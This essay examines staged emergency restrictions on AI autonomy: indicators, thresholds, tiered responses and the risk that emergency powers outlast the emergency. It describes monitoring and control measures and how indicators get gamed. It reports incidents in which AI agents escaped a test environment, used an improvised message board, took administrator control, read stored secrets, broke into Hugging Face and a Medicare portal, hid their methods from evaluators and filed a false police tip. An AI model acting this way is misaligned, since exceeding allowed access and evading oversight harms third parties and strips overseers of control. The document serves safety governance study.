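# Staged emergency restrictions on AI autonomy, fail-safe institutions and the entrenchment of emergency powers

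## What a staged emergency regime is and the argument for it

A staged emergency regime is a set of rules, written before any emergency, that imposes stronger restrictions as signs of danger grow and lifts them as the signs recede. Trading halts during steep stock market falls and automatic shutdowns of nuclear reactors work on a similar but simpler principle. Since 2024, researchers, AI company employees and some lawmakers have called for broadly similar emergency preparations for AI. A staged regime would let an operator or a government withdraw some of an AI system's permissions while people are still working out how serious the problem is.

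In an invented case, a logistics company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, manage part of its computer network. The agent installs updates, opens and closes staff accounts, and reroutes traffic when a link fails. Its autonomy is the range of actions it can take without a person approving each one. The company's engineers count how many times each week the agent tries to reach a system that its task does not require. This count is an indicator, something people measure or report because they take it as a sign of danger. In an ordinary week, the count is one or two.

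The engineers agreed beforehand on what happens if the indicator climbs. At five in a week, the agent loses its permission to create accounts. At ten, it may only install routine updates from a fixed list, and the night shift does the rest of its work. At twenty, it can look at the network but not change anything. These numbers are thresholds, the values of the indicator at which the company considers or imposes a restriction. Each step, with its threshold and restrictions, is a tier. A trigger is the rule that connects a crossed threshold to a restriction, either automatically or through a person's decision. Here software applies the restrictions at five and ten, while the duty manager has to order the one at twenty. Handing the agent's work to the night shift is a transfer of control. The company could also transfer control to a backup system or an earlier version of the agent. After four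 quiet weeks, the permissions return one tier at a time.

The company doesn't simply switch the agent off, because stopping it halfway through an update might leave a warehouse without a network. The company wants a safe state, the condition in which a stopped or restricted system does the least harm. Here, that is a network still running on the last settings the engineers trust. Reaching it can take more than withdrawing permissions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a requirement to undo what a system did with permissions it should not have had, including the accounts it created and the settings it changed. The company has also made its arrangement fail-safe, so that a failure leads to the safe state without further action. If the counting software breaks, the agent drops to read-only access.

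The example follows a sequence that *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and AI, sets out in more general form. Crossing a threshold narrows the actions open to the system, and repeated crossings return it to more conservative behaviour. If the high-risk state lasts, a person must authorise each action before it takes effect. Whoever sets the thresholds must weigh the risk of missing trouble or catching it late, if they are too high, against false alarms and overloaded reviewers, if they are too low. For power grids and other critical infrastructure, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) allows high autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

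### Kill switches, regulation and company promises

A kill switch is a single all-or-nothing action. It suits a machine like an escalator, where the hazard is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the power to halt running systems, uses the escalator as its example of a simple stop and treats process plants separately, under sequenced shutdown. Political language blurs this distinction. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require developers to be able to suspend single accounts as well as stop a model altogether, so it has some features of a staged regime despite its name.

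The far end of the range is the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher (2025) propose in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier AI work worldwide on demand. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, regard human extinction as a likely result of the present course of AI development. A staged regime might have such a halt as its top tier, but it would operate well below that tier most of the time.

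Ordinary regulation imposes permanent duties. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A staged regime, by contrast, is mostly dormant until an emergency and is supposed to become dormant again afterwards.

A staged emergency regime most closely resembles a frontier safety policy, a developer's published commitment to take set precautions when its models reach set dangerous capabilities. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.) Both have thresholds and prescribed responses, but with a frontier safety policy, the developer writes the policy, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed the line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the policies also vary from developer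 to developer in the risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what follows when a model reaches one.

### The argument in six premises

Supporters rarely set out the whole case in one place. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI systems can cause grave harm faster than ordinary lawmaking can respond.
2. Indicators warn of the danger in time.
3. Those in charge can match restrictions to the danger, and will apply them when they are due.
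4. The restricted state is safer than the unrestricted one.
5. Those who hold the power use it on good evidence and under review.
6. They give the power back when the danger has passed.

If all six premises hold, it makes sense to write the rules now and keep them inactive until an emergency. If premise 2 fails, the restrictions arrive late or at random. If premise 4 fails, the restrictions themselves cause harm, as when a hospital loses a system whose work its staff can no longer do by hand. Premises 5 and 6 matter little when a logistics company narrows its own agent's permissions. They matter a great deal once a government can order the same thing for everybody, because emergency powers can become entrenched. Entrenchment is the survival of an emergency power, or of its effects, after the emergency that justified it.

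Preparing early has support within the AI industry and in China. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that prominent Chinese scientists signed a call for AI "emergency preparedness" institutions in September 2024, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services a year later.

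### Premise 1: can harm outrun lawmaking?

The slowness of lawmaking is the easier half of the argument to show. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, and the government repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech. In March 2025 a minister was still promising a consultation "in due course". The government had published no bill by the time the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate in January 2026, and the responsible minister had told a committee that she was thinking of specific areas rather than one "big all-encompassing bill".

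Some of that delay was a choice, though, and a frightened parliament might move much faster. Executives can move faster still. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law, which was written for other purposes, to have a frontier model taken offline. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, discusses that episode alongside the government's failure to meet its own deadline for an AI governance framework. So a state without prepared rules may still act quickly. A staged regime would give it an agreed idea of when to act, how far to go and when to stop.

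The harder half is whether AI can do grave harm at that speed. Most of the argument concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The British government commissioned a study of such incidents from the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Its most important point for premise 1 is that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. If so, a legislature that waits for a clear emergency may act too late.

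Somani and colleagues also found little preparation for a loss of control. Experts have no consensus on which capabilities could lead to one or on the best warning signs. Detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently under test than in use. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for detection, escalation protocols that developers rehearse regularly, and rapid, flexible containment measures. Their work is good evidence that institutions are unprepared, but it does not measure how fast an incident would unfold.

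*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by what people could still do about them. It uses the narrower definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher offers no response plan for the impossible cases because he thinks none would work and they can only be prevented, for example with physical shutdown controls on power stations that no software can bypass. He divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In adversarial incidents, a system works against the people trying to control it. Accidental incidents arise from the arrangement as a whole, such as when many AI systems react to one another faster than anyone can follow.

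For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions that operators set up in advance and can quickly reset. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, a series of deliberate steps that need authorisation at increasingly high levels and stay in force until someone has verified that the danger is gone. The scale of the response then depends on severity.

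| Class | How far the response reaches | Escalation, for adversarial incidents | Circuit breakers, for accidental incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little beyond a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the affected system | Automatic stops, compulsory human checkpoints |
| 1 | Major restrictions on computing and networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
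| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Loss of power and production, with catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

His rule is to move up a class when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response itself would do. This is a very high threshold at Class 2, where cutting power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable at that level because of the harm a false alarm would do.

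On timing, the taxonomy supports premise 1 for only some losses of control. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people make decisions, and that a capable system that has just escaped its operators' control may be vulnerable only briefly. But he also includes "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over years and lose the skill to manage without it. That could be as grave as anything else on his list, though ordinary lawmaking has plenty of time to deal with it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also sorts losses of control by severity, from minor deviations that fall below the level of a national emergency to human extinction. An emergency regime is most useful between these extremes, where containment is difficult but possible.

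This argument rests on scenarios and on analogies with markets, grids and reactors, so it faces the oldest objection, that the danger remains speculative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives this objection real support. Loss of control would require capable systems, a tendency to use those capabilities against oversight, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, although the length of task that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

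*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) assesses the evidence more systematically. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three authors separately rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study scored high on real-world relevance. The paper rates loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. In one much-discussed experiment with 16 models, a harmful act was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the result may show problem-solving rather than a drive to survive. The two studies of autonomous replication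 had conflicting findings.

Sceptics can fairly take comfort from this, especially since Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured alarming results. But the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the evidence may never reach the standard a sceptic would like, because a fully realistic experiment on the most dangerous properties would itself be irresponsible. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) describes a more recent incident, in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It is hard to attribute an attack on a real company to an artificial setting, though a model that does this is still a long way from one that nobody can bring back under control.

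The evidence supports a modest form of Premise 1. Fast and serious harm is credible enough to justify preparing restrictions that impose little burden, either on standby or when triggered by mistake. Most of Class 0 fits this description. The evidence is much too thin to justify a standing power to shut down national infrastructure on an early warning.

### Where the disagreement is sharpest

Premises 2 and 5 attract the most dispute. The doubts about premise 2 come from people who take the danger seriously. Somani and colleagues found no agreed warning signs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even agreed thresholds might not help much, because interactions between capabilities can make it hard to know when a system has crossed one. Waiting for certainty would not solve the problem, because by the top level of the warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's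 *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures have already stopped working.

The dispute over premise 5 is about motive and trust. When the 1,200 employees made their request, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief found two main complaints among the hostile replies. One was that the signatories could slow down without asking the government. The other was regulatory capture, in which established companies would get the state to hold back competitors in the name of safety. Meanwhile, members of Congress from both parties have demanded that the administration be more open about its dealings with AI companies.

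Premise 6 gets far less attention than the others in writing about AI, and it may be the weakest. Gruetzemacher points out that one sure way to keep a contained system from returning is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely. He doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Yet his escalation ladder keeps each measure in force until someone has verified that the danger is gone, and it sets no deadline for that verification.

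## Indicators and thresholds: can danger be seen in time?

Premise 2 is that indicators will reveal the danger in time. This requires something measurable to change before the harm occurs. People then have to notice the change, take it seriously and act while acting still helps. In 2026, AI developers sometimes noticed such changes too late, and sometimes noticed them early but carried on.

### Four kinds of indicator

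The earliest indicators are proxies, quantities that tend to rise with the danger but don't measure it directly. The usual example is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator could learn about a powerful model before it exists. But compute gives little idea of what the model will do once someone gives it passwords and a task. In the public consultation for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 25 of the 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen thought compute thresholds would quickly become outdated, partly because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computation.

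Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. They may give months of warning if developers run them before release, and developers can add a margin by setting a warning threshold below the level of unacceptable risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI that does this. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs extra protection and oversight before work continues.

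A capability test doesn't show what a model tends to do, though, and someone has to run it at the right time. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to monitor models that developers were using internally.

Some capability thresholds are also much easier to state than to measure. Clymer and colleagues consider most of a laboratory's research and engineering automated when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. No laboratory will run that experiment, so they suggest tracking how much code the agents write, whether the agents can do tasks that take a researcher weeks, and how helpful the technical staff find them. Clymer and colleagues call their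 thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

Signs from observed behaviour, such as the logistics company's weekly count, unexplained network traffic and near misses, give more direct evidence of danger because they show what a system does in practice. But the delay before anyone notices them can be seconds or months, depending on who is looking. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring agents after a session ends, so a warning may come when the agent's code is already in use.

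Harm already done is the clearest indicator of danger, but it is the last to appear. Bank capital ratios also lag, because they fall only once a bank has recorded its losses. Harm can still be a useful warning if the first break-in or injury is small and worse would otherwise follow.

The early indicators leave plenty of time to act but are weak evidence of danger, and strong evidence comes when little time is left. An operator therefore has to decide how much evidence to require before imposing each restriction.

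### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose an operator must either impose one particular restriction or do nothing. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the danger is real. Let *C* be the cost of a needless restriction. Let *B* be the net loss avoided if the danger is real, which is the harm the restriction prevents minus what the restriction itself costs. Restricting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is worth doing when

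*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Now take a system that is dangerous in one week out of 1,000. Its monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the dangerous weeks and, by mistake, in 1% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 weeks, the average result looks like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous weeks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe weeks | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
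| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, signal real danger. The monitor is fairly accurate, but safe weeks are so common that false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

Whether 8% is enough depends on the restriction. Throttling means slowing the system down and holding back its riskier actions. If *B* is 20 times *C* for throttling, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the alarm justifies it. Shutdown might prevent more harm, but it also does much more harm if the alarm is false. If *B* is only 5 times *C* for a shutdown, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the alarm does not justify it.

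The formula compares one restriction with doing nothing. Choosing between two restrictions depends on how much they differ in the harm they do when needless and the harm they prevent when justified. Suppose a needless throttle does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 20, while a needless shutdown does 10 and a justified one prevents 50. Moving from throttling to shutdown adds 9 units of harm if the restriction is needless and prevents 30 more if it is justified, so shutdown is the better choice only when the probability of danger is above 9/39, or about 23%. At 20%, shutdown is better than doing nothing, but throttling is better still.

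If a second monitor with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, the probability of danger would rise from 8% to 89%. Two monitors that read the same logs will share some mistakes, so the real figure would usually be lower.

False alarms also add up across systems. A single system would produce one about every two years, but a company with 1,000 such systems would get about ten a week, along with roughly one real alarm. Its reviewers might well stop taking any alarm seriously.

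This calculation depends on how often danger occurs, and nobody knows the true rate for a serious loss of control. If danger occurs in one week out of 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the same alarm means only a 0.9% probability of danger, which doesn't justify even throttling. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that there is no established way to break a loss of control into steps and assign them probabilities, and that the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero.

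The estimate of *B* can also be abused. If someone puts *B* at 20,000 times *C*, the threshold falls to 0.005%. That is half the chance of danger in a week with no alarm, so the rule would recommend a permanent restriction. The person might be right about the stakes, but nobody should be able to justify a permanent restriction with an unchecked guess about *B*. The rule is more reliable for restrictions that do little harm and are easy to reverse, because they remain reasonable across a wide range of guesses.

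### The time condition

Even a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. A restriction works only if

detection time + decision time + execution time < time to harm.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control to include cases where people can still stop a system but not soon enough to prevent serious harm. One hazard it identifies is a stop command that arrives after the agent has produced something dangerous. Causes include organisational procedures that delay the right decision after the responsible people have reached it, and signals that sit in a queue. The paper also questions whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, given how fast agents act. It recommends that developers measure the time from alert to intervention, publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

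The time condition often conflicts with the decision rule. Waiting for a second alarm would make a shutdown much easier to justify, but the system keeps running in the meantime. A less disruptive restriction, such as throttling, can ease the conflict. If throttling slows the system enough to lengthen the time to harm, the operator can throttle on the first alarm and use the extra time to decide whether to shut the system down.

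### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 records in unusual detail how these delays add up. The company was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. In May, agents began leaving one another messages on an internal service OpenAI had set up for something else, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw examples of both around 26 May.

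On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the internal service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it with new protections, and testing resumed on 7 July.

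By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Fortune (2026), using Hugging Face's dates, puts the start of the attack at 9 July.) Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits much of the detection to the company's own AI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

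OpenAI's next alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. They found evidence of the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI made it public on 21 July.

OpenAI had its first sign more than six weeks before the break-in and a formal alarm two weeks before it. Detection was early enough, and the main failure was in deciding how to respond. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had an improvised message board, or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May. Part of the trouble may have been that no one was clearly responsible for the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later as misalignment, in which models pursue a task by means their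 developer did not intend.

Execution was slow too. Five and a half hours passed between the alarm on 19 July and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

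Even without hindsight, a pause was probably justified when the decision was made on 27 June. The agents were being tested on hacking skill with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and they were moving through the network in a way nobody had planned. On-call staff deal with many alarms that come to nothing, and the one that mattered is easier to pick out afterwards. But pausing a test for a few days does little harm, so the decision rule sets a low threshold for it. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

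OpenAI is now developing severity-based triggers that will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how to respond to each. It also plans to decide who may pause an activity and who may approve resuming it. OpenAI already had a better indicator in the automatic review system from its public products, but had not been using it in the tests. When the company ran that system over records of the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

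### Reporting deadlines and actual delays

A government can't act on warning signs that only a developer has seen, so several recent rules set deadlines for developers to report incidents. Zhang and colleagues compare them. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, gives them 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU Code of Practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

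The delays in three incidents of 2026 were much longer:

| Incident | Date of the event | Developer told those affected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July (start) | 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent reached public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*).

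Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives a timeline of the delays. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face incident. It then took nearly four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, and did so by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Somebody read the email on 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber threats, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He had good reason to say so, but his own government took 11 days after the email was read to ask OpenAI for details.

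The Philadelphia case was smaller. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October.

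Stricter reporting deadlines would have helped less than these figures suggest. Deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of an incident, so they could not have shortened the two months in which OpenAI overlooked the Medicare breach. A deadline might have shortened the four weeks after that, but only if the breach counted as reportable. It is uncertain whether the rules cover even the most serious of the three cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not apply to the internal model that OpenAI mainly blames.

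### Would the criteria catch real incidents?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out which incidents such rules would catch. They drew up eight criteria, based on AI regulation and on older reporting systems in health, finance and cybersecurity, and arranged them as a flowchart. Assessors first check whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Three kinds of event then go straight to the highest level, whether or not anyone has been hurt: help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft or leak of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer. For everything else, assessors consider links with earlier incidents, the type, severity, reversibility and cross-border spread of the harm, and near misses.

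The flowchart sorts incidents into three classes. "Escalate" means that an incident needs international coordination, "alert" that other countries should get information or support, and "discard" that no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues ran ten documented incidents through the flowchart, asking at each point what the evidence available at the time would have shown. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five incidents were classed as escalate, two as alert and three as discard.

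The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious role for AI, such as a spying campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool. They were harder to apply to harm that builds up gradually. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image would score only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, and the case reached "escalate" only because the criteria allow assessors to group related incidents. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and does not provide for grouping. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

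OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The flowchart discards this case because AI did not cause the shooting. It is still relevant to premise 2 as an example of an important kind of failure, in which an indicator works but the warning is not acted on.

Most legal triggers require confirmed harm, and this is the most important finding for a staged regime. Under SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues read it, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Only one SB 53 trigger works before any harm, and it applies when a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls. The EU AI Act's categories of serious incident also require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Rules that require harm are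 sensible for assigning blame but poor for early warning. The AI Kill Switch Act likewise depends on its definition of a covered incident.

Public health, by contrast, has long used rules that don't wait for an outbreak. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would allow similar triggers for AI when severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and nobody can see both the cause and the effect. That last condition is common with AI. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn what the person did next, while the authorities who could find out don't know that the conversation took place.

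Triggers also work badly for harm that never stops. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the existence of such harm would either stay on permanently or never go off. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally, much as banks do when they monitor fraud. This would require agreed definitions and continuous data, and developers currently hold most of the data.

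The sample of ten incidents is small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. All ten had also already attracted attention, so the study provides some evidence about missed dangers but almost none about false alarms. Criteria that flag every serious incident might also flag hundreds of trivial ones.

### What experts agree on

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate statements about thresholds, and 166 took part, from government, business, universities and civil society. They each rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement with the highest average, 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54. The lowest average, −1.43, was for letting AI companies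 set thresholds alone. Letting governments alone set them averaged −0.42.

Respondents agreed much less about what should follow when a system crosses a threshold. Most thought the company should disclose the crossing and examine the system further before deployment, but they did not agree on stronger measures. Using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development was among the most divisive proposals in the survey.

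Training compute divided respondents most. Those outside the private sector tended to favour using it to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (0.79), while those in the private sector leaned slightly against (−0.17). Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33).

The survey is two years old and measures opinion, so it can't show that thresholds work. Schuett and colleagues also concede that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The support for outside verification is still hard to dismiss, especially after a summer in which Australia had to rely on OpenAI to report its own agent. But a staged regime needs restrictions as well as closer scrutiny, and experts who agree on scrutiny haven't necessarily agreed on restrictions.

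### Indicators that become targets

Participants in the consultation also raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a developer can stay below a compute threshold by training more efficiently and still produce a model as capable as those the regulator had in mind. Incident counts are just as vulnerable. If a department would lose its AI agent after ten incidents in a week, its staff have a reason to record only nine.

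AI systems can also undermine indicators. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting the right result by unintended means, and that agents sometimes tried to hide their methods from evaluators. A test score may therefore not reflect the ability or restraint that the developer wanted to measure.

Indicators can also become less reliable without anyone gaming them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how staff might remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and grant one exception after another, each for a sensible reason. A new model can make indicators unreliable immediately, because the monitors are still set up for the old one. Operators can limit the problem by recalibrating the monitors after every upgrade and by using several indicators that are unlikely to fail together.

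These precautions matter more as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Suppose the monitor's detection rate in the worked example fell from 90% to 45% while its false alarm rate stayed the same. An alarm would then mean a 4.3% chance of danger, slightly too low to justify even throttling, and more than half of the dangerous weeks would pass without an alarm.

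## Tiers: matching the restriction to the danger

Premise 3 begins with the claim that those in charge can match restrictions to the danger. In the worked example, an alarm justified throttling but not a shutdown. An operator who could only shut the system down would have to ignore that alarm or overreact to it. Intermediate tiers solve this problem only if each restriction works against the danger in question, and even a severe restriction may not.

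### What each restriction does to a running service

A commercial AI service consists of copies of a model running in data centres, plus the software around them. That software checks who is asking, passes on the request and filters the answer. When the model works as an agent, the software also carries out the model's actions, such as running code or opening a web page. Many restrictions change only this software, so an operator can apply and reverse them quickly.

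With extra logging, the operator records more of the requests, answers and actions. This doesn't stop any of them, but it makes trouble easier to detect and investigate if somebody reads the logs. Users also lose some privacy.

Throttling limits how many requests an AI service accepts, how many agents run at once or how fast they can act. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for markets where AI agents trade with one another. The market's operators would raise the price of transactions or limit how often particular agents could act. They could also quarantine an agent and cap its resources if it took too much computing power or created new agents too quickly. Throttling is much less useful when a single answer or action can do the harm.

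Disabling one capability means removing a tool, such as web access, or blocking one kind of request. Removing the tool is more dependable, because blocking relies on a filter that has to recognise the requests, and people can rephrase them. Google disabled a capability in February 2024, when it paused image generation of people in Gemini. Zhang and colleagues cite this as an example of a company's response to a comparatively minor incident.

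An operator can also narrow access by cutting off some customers or admitting only those it has vetted. In early 2026, Chinese regulators limited the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to cut off risky patterns of activity, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Narrower access is a good response to misuse by outsiders, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents involved were OpenAI's own.

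The operator returns to an earlier version by loading an older model and sending requests to it. This removes a fault that came with the new model, as long as the operator has kept the old one in working order. Software that customers built around the new model may stop working.

A suspended service takes no new work but stays ready to restart. A full shutdown ends every running copy, cancels scheduled jobs and withdraws the system's credentials. Both depend on knowing where all the copies are. In July, OpenAI at first overlooked one version of the model family it was shutting down.

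These restrictions run roughly from mild to severe, but how severe each one is depends on the user. A translation agency might not notice the loss of web access, while a news-monitoring firm would have no service left to offer. The effect of a restriction also depends on the danger, so a regime may need a separate set of tiers for each danger.

### Four schemes compared

Four recent schemes set out tiers in some detail. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a ladder of remedies for the US government. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted an emergency response guide for generative AI in September 2025, which is described in Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse,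 Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes the yellow and red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use to classify models and adapts them to models that anyone can download. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes pause protocols for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at every kind of mental work.

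| Scheme | Threshold | Restriction or response | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's ladder | Narrow way around a model's safeguards | Patch and monitoring | Any restriction lapses without a validated finding and a written determination by the deadline |
| | Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditional deployment, narrower access, more logging | Same |
| | High-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, compulsory fixes | Same |
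| | Acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, escalation across government | Same |
| Chinese guide | Four levels of incident severity | The provider's own plan for that level, with immediate reporting at level 3 and above | Recovery and testing of the service |
| Yellow and red lines | Green zone, below the yellow line | Routine deployment with monitoring | None needed |
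| | Yellow zone | Stronger safeguards, controlled deployment | Risk falls to an acceptable level |
| | Red zone | Suspension of development, deployment or both | New evaluation finds the risk acceptable |
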